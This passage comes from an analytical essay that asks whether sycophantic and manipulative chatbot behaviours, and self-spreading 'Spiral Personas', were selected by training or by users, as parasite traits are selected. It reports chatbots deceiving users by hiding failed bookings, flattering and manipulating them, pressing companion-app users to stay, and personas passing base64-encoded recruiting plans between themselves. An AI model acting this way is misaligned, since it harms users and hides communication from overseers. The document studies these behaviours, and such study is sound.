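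The swap kept the starting model, the questions and the responses the same, so it shows that the preference training caused the change. But the training rewarded resemblance to a more capable model, and giving way came along with it, like the hitchhiking traits that Soubki and colleagues described. Nobody rewarded these responses for pleasing someone who had objected, so the increase in OLMo 3 looks like a side effect.

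Why the large model gave way so often is a separate question. If its own developers had trained it on ratings that favoured agreement, the habit could have been selected in the large model and inherited by OLMo 3, where it would be a side effect at first. Across 15 further models, the difference between the two writers' rates of giving way explained about three quarters of the variation in the new models' rates.

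This inheritance is the main weakness of the convergence test. If ten chatbots from ten companies all back down when users object, users' approval might have selected the behaviour ten times, or only once, with the other chatbots picking it up through training data. To tell which, researchers would need to know which models supplied the examples and preferences used in training, and companies often do not publish this. The five model families in Yao and colleagues' study are built on only four base models, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1.

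### What users like and what it does to them

Research on real conversations suggests that people often approve of responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, which could badly distort a user's picture of reality, made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

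In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and seemed to regret it. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted for them wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

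Users rated whole conversations, so the higher ratings don't show that they preferred the harmful part. Someone in distress might rate any attentive reply highly, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Whether this approval could select the behaviour depends on the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies of this kind, generated 32 responses to each, and picked the ones that scored highest with a reward model of the sort used to train Claude. Choosing by score barely changed how often the replies were harmful. Users' approval would favour such replies, but this reward model seems to be nearly neutral, so it wouldn't remove a tendency that came from somewhere else.

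Sharma and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and others on real conflicts, in which people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic figures showing sycophancy in 25 per cent of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, both higher than the rate elsewhere.

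### Companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers gain if users keep coming back. If such a chatbot responds to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting at what they will miss, the reply looks designed to keep them there, but it could have arisen in at least three ways. The developer may have trained the chatbot on how long people stay, which could select the behaviour. The chatbot may be imitating clingy lovers in novels and films. Or the company may have given it written instructions to discourage people from leaving.

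Instructions alone can have a considerable effect. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden aim. Among those who saw warnings pointing out its tactics, beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that aim. The experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it measures the effect of the warnings better than the strength of the manipulation. It does show that a chatbot can influence people without any training that favoured doing so.

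The evidence from companion apps is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues mention a study that found six kinds of harmful behaviour in conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. People tend to post striking conversations, so the sample probably overrepresents them. People may also become attached without any pressure. Some users in the Claude study treated the chatbot as a spouse, marked anniversaries with it and worried about losing it.

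A developer could test whether training selected a chatbot's pressure on users to stay by training two copies with the same instructions, one on a reward for longer conversations and the other on a reward that ignored length. If only the first copy pressed users who were saying goodbye, and mostly those who tended to give in, that would be strong evidence of selection.

### The behaviours against Poulin's criteria

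For AI systems, reward replaces fitness in Poulin's criteria, and purposive design becomes a close match between the behaviour and the circumstances in which it earns reward. A behaviour can meet both criteria without being harmful. In the therapy experiment, the reward also favoured giving good advice to users who wanted it, so the table includes a behaviour that helps users.

| Behaviour | Complexity | Fit to the reward | Gain in reward | Separate origins | Verdict |
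|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful habits in susceptible users | High: the model has to tell users apart | Close: it does this only with users who reward it | Yes, from simulated users | Harm also arose in Gemma-2, but with the same simulated users | Selected, in simulation |
| Hiding failed bookings or steering users away from booking | Moderate: one tactic replaces another when a filter blocks it | Close: it avoids the admission that earns a bad rating | Yes, from simulated users | As above | Selected, in simulation |
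| Correcting users' mistakes | Low | Good: it increases on questions where it scores higher | Yes, on most questions tested | Similar results with several reward models, whose data may overlap | Selected where accuracy earns more, and it helps the user |
| Deferring to a claim in the question | Moderate: it varies with the source's credibility | Poor: it is present before anyone rates a response | Varies by question | Four base models, which probably share much of their text | Side effect of predicting text, and often useful |
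| Giving way to an objection | Low: often the same for firm and loose answers | Mixed: in Tülu 3 it appears before preference training | Varies by question | Common, but it can pass between models through training data | Side effect in OLMo 3, undecided elsewhere |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 | Low: a general shift towards pleasing the user | Fair: it followed the use of ratings, but other things changed too | Probably: users in the trial liked the model | One case | Undecided, though selection is likely to have contributed |
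| Confirming users' distorted beliefs | Low | Unknown | Users approve, but the reward model tested was nearly neutral | Studied only in Claude | Undecided |
| Companion apps pressing users to stay | Possibly high, if it depends on the user and the moment | Unknown without the developer's reward | Plausible, if the developer rewards long use | Unknown: apps may share models or instructions | Undecided |

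## Do chatbot personas that spread through their users behave like parasites?

A text can pass from one user to another, unlike a habit stored in a model's parameters. If someone posts a chatbot's passage online, and a stranger pastes it into another chatbot and posts the similar passage it writes, the text has reproduced with the help of two people and two chatbots. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, reported that something like this was already happening.

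In about early April 2025, people began announcing on Reddit that their AI had "awakened". Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. In long conversations, it had begun to write as a named character that claimed to be self-aware and had a mystical interest in spirals and recursion. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. The users gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests and posted the chatbot's poems, pictures and manifestos instead. Some eventually posted almost nothing but its text. Others set up forums or websites, or campaigned for AI rights.

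Two kinds of text could carry a persona into another chat. A "seed" is a short prompt that elicits a persona of this general type. A "spore" is a fuller record of one particular persona, which a user can load into a new chat or another company's model to recreate it. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half the time they produced a persona of this type.

### How Lopez found her cases

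She read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, without using AI, and recorded 115 cases. When a reader asked for a total, she guessed between 2,000 and 10,000 and said she was not at all confident. Press reports in 2026 gave only the upper figure. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Verge, gives her estimate as about 10,000.

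Lopez could find only people who had posted about their persona, so her cases can't show how often a persona gets its user to spread anything. Wesołowska and Wesołowski had a similar problem because they searched for infected snails by looking for pulsing broodsacs. Lopez also found few full conversations, so she mostly saw what users posted and not what led up to it. She lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of Reddit users without a persona.

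She calls a persona a parasite only if it harms its user. She judged that most personas did harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. When a reader questioned that judgment, she agreed she might have overstated it and edited the post.

Lopez also wrote *Parasitic AI*, which the non-profit CivAI published in March 2026. It seems to use the same Reddit accounts as her earlier report, so it updates that report but doesn't check it independently. In 2025 she had called it "a very consistent development" for a persona to start a project, such as spreading seeds or founding a forum, but in 2026 she put the figure at about 30 per cent of cases. She also wrote that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed.

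The second finding limits how much the personas can have spread from one case to another. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cases began with a seed from an earlier case and the other 80 arose without one. Each case then produced 0.2 new ones on average. If cases stopped arising without seeds, 100 cases would lead to 20 more, then 4, then about 1, and the chain would end. As long as most cases in the whole outbreak arise without a seed, each case produces on average less than half a new one. The true share of seeded cases may be higher than it looks, since users may not mention a seed or may have forgotten it.

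### The text as the parasite

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what parasitology would predict if the comparison with parasites were correct. Douglas argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. He compares the pattern to a virus because it can't act without a host. In Dawkins's terms, the persona would be part of the pattern's extended phenotype, as the amphipod's clinging is part of the worm's. The objection that models don't reproduce has less force here, because people copy the texts that carry the pattern, and the copies can differ.

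A persona's apparent good intentions are little evidence that the pattern is harmless. If people more often repost seeds that produce personas pleading not to be forgotten, those seeds will become more common, whether or not anything is suffering. Douglas allows that some personas might sincerely want peace and friendship, but argues that the pattern could still have spread because it exploits people.

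One reader objected to Lopez that her users might be altruists. If they believed that a sentient being was in trouble, they would naturally post its messages, whereas the hosts of parasites don't usually volunteer. Lopez replied that an ant infected with the fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite. She is right that selection can favour a text whether or not its readers are willing. But the reader's stronger point was that nobody can predict how far a text will spread without knowing why people pass it on instead of the hundreds of others they see. If they pass it on because they believe it, researchers need to study how they come to believe it.

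### Routes and harm

A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster but lose the host sooner. Douglas expects the balance to depend on how the pattern spreads, and describes four routes.

- If it depends on a long relationship with one user, it should do little harm, because it needs the user to keep coming back.
- If it depends on users posting seeds, it can do more harm, since they need to function only long enough to post. A public breakdown might even attract attention to it.
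- If it spreads by getting into the text on which companies train later models, the user's health hardly matters once the text is online.
- If chatbots pass it directly to one another, nothing selects against harming people.

Suppose one text leads its users to post two seeds a week for 30 weeks, while another leads its users to post ten a week until they break down after four weeks. The first gets 60 seeds from each user and the second gets 40, so selection favours the milder text. If the second text's users lasted seven weeks, it would get 70 seeds from each, and selection would favour it despite the harm.

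The first route fits biology least well. In biology, direct transmission means that a parasite passes from one host to another through close contact, but a persona that keeps one user coming back for months doesn't reach anyone new. It may well be gentler than one that spreads through Reddit, but that could just be because people leave chatbots that upset them.

### What Douglas predicted

Douglas's most testable prediction is that distinct strains should appear within about a year. Some should specialise in long relationships and others in rapid spread, with different strains for different websites and kinds of people. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, he wrote, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that mixed several routes would also count against the comparison with parasites. He added that distinct strains might take longer to appear if cases stayed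 rare, but that parasitology would then be little use for predicting what happens.

He also expected features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish for continuity and campaigning for AI rights, to last longer than decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies trained their models to avoid these personas, he expected subtler ones to appear within months. He was least sure about harm, but expected more mild and severe cases than moderate ones.

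As of early October 2026, there is little sign of separate strains. Știrile ProTV reports that chatbots in this state used the same language and pursued the same aims whichever company had made them. The report mostly covers cases from 2025, and nobody seems to have counted strains since, so it is weak evidence about the past year. Știrile ProTV also describes newer models as more cautious about the spiral but not immune. If selection is strong, this caution should favour personas that get round it, but no clear example has come to light.

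A possible exception is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) that opened at the end of January 2026. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the network had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days and that its agents seem to have created a religion called Crustafarianism. This could be an example of Douglas's fourth route. But there is no evidence that the religion descends from the Spiral Personas, and people may have contributed more to it than it seems, because the agents' makers can give them a personality through their instructions (Michigan Public, 2026).

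### A habit of GPT-4o?

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's training gave GPT-4o a tendency to talk this way, and that users encountered it independently. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing like these cases before January 2025. After a few early cases, the number jumped at the beginning of April, a few days after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March. She considers that update the most likely cause. The sycophantic version was released in late April, too late to explain the jump. Users also attributed the jump to the memory of past chats that ChatGPT gained on 10 April, but most of that rollout came after the jump too.

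Cases of a disease that passes from person to person usually build up over several rounds of infection, while a sudden jump suggests a common source, such as a shared meal. The jump in April looks more like the second pattern, with the update as the common source. This isn't conclusive, because cases that double every few days can also seem to appear suddenly, and Lopez dated the cases from what people posted.

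Models other than GPT-4o can enter the same state. Anthropic found that two copies of its Claude Opus 4 talking to each other tended to drift towards spiritual themes, sometimes with spiral symbols. Smartmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech account of the article in The Verge, says that a similar state can be induced in Google's small Gemma 3 4B, whose training data end in August 2024. If so, a model can imitate the Spiral Personas of 2025 without having been trained on text about them. Lopez thinks that almost any model will produce such a persona if the user tries, but that GPT-4o was practically the only one to do so unprompted.

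A seed may therefore be only a trigger. Douglas and a reader of Lopez's post both compare these patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. The reader argued that a prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. If seeds work like this, the persona depends on the model and the user, and differences between seeds disappear in the next chat. The second term in Price's equation would then cancel any gain from selection, as it did for the caterpillars that died high up only because they had started on taller trees.

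In something close to a control experiment, another reader gave two models text from a generator of meaningless New Age prose, and both replied with more mysticism. A scrambled mixture of two mystical books had no such effect on any model tried. This suggests that coherent mystical text is enough, even when no persona wrote it. But a third reader reported that one compressed description of a persona brought back the same character in models from several companies, so spores may carry more information than seeds. Both reports are anecdotes, and the third reader was describing a months-long period of delusion.

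The users contributed too. In Dagens PS's *Spiralism*, the psychiatrist Joe Pierre says that people readily attribute human qualities to computers, and that the user and the model drift away from reality together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked, but it studies delusions rather than the spread of personas. In one case, the user supplied the theme by giving the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. In another, the user brought articles that contradicted the chatbot, which dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger.

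Training could have selected the behaviour even if nothing spread from user to user. A commenter on Douglas's post argues that vaguely spiritual nonsense is common in training text and delights some users, so a model trained on approval would learn to produce it and steer suitable conversations towards it. In that case, seeds and spores would not explain the behaviour. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues from a formal model that a chatbot biased towards agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Neither the comment nor the paper shows that OpenAI's training rewarded talk of spirals in particular.

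### The decline

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and brought it back a few days later, after users campaigned for its return. Smartmania reports that the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 and that many Spiralist accounts then went quiet, though Lopez said that about half were still running. CivAI also gives a figure of about half, but counts from August 2025.

The other reports are informal. The commenter who argued for training wrote that the "extinction of 4o" seemed to have ended new cases on any scale. In the same discussion, a moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI estimated, without analysing any data, that the forum was getting between a third and a half as many such posts as before. Someone who had tracked the original cases, evidently Lopez, said that the recount that found half of them still active was done in December 2025. If the half in the other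 reports is the same figure, much of the decline came before GPT-4o's final removal. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since people lose interest or recover, and Lopez chose accounts that were active when she found them.

The number of new cases is stronger evidence than the decline of old ones, because a user can keep an established persona going on another model, while someone who has never used GPT-4o could only acquire one from a seed or from a different model with the same tendency. Lopez found new cases after 7 August 2025, but GPT-4o was available again within days, so it could have produced them.

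### Poulin's criteria

The Spiral Personas get a mixed result on Poulin's criteria. Their behaviour is complex, because flattering the user, claiming to be in need and supplying a text to post all help a persona spread. But cults and chain letters combine the same tactics, and both appear in models' training data, so the combination may have come from there.

Some texts also look designed to spread. Lopez decoded an exchange that two personas had written in base64, a simple text encoding. It included a schedule for posting on several sites and told recruits to paste a prompt into multiple AI systems and report back. In a worm, which cannot plan, behaviour this well suited to spreading would suggest a long history of selection. Apparent design is much weaker evidence of selection here, because a language model can write a plan for spreading a message on its first attempt. Douglas accepts that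 this kind of reasoning may make the comparison with parasites less accurate.

The personas' results would do a parasite little good. Lopez found that the forums users created typically had about ten subscribers and that only the creator posted in them. The users cared mainly about their own AI. This is a bit like a parasite making an amphipod swim to the surface of a pond without ducks. The clearest gain was GPT-4o's, because the campaign for its return kept it running for another six months. One OpenAI employee wrote that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". But Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* reports that the campaign is hard to link directly to the Spiral Personas, and keeping the model also preserved all its other habits.

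There is also little evidence that the personas arose separately on different models. They appeared on models from several companies, but almost always among people who had used ChatGPT first, and the models had learned from much of the same text. Lopez knew of only a few cases that didn't involve ChatGPT, including one user who seemed to have used only the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Researchers could test for a spreading pattern by passing seeds along a chain. They would give a seed to a model, ask the persona for a new seed, and give that to a fresh copy of the model. Different chains would start from seeds that differ in some arbitrary detail, such as a symbol, and control chains would start from mystical prose that no persona had written. If the chains kept their differences, the texts would have the inheritance that selection requires. If they all ended up with the same spirals, the pattern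 would be coming from the model. To find out whether selection acts on any differences, researchers would then have to count how often people repost each version and check whether the most reposted versions produce new cases among people who have never used GPT-4o.
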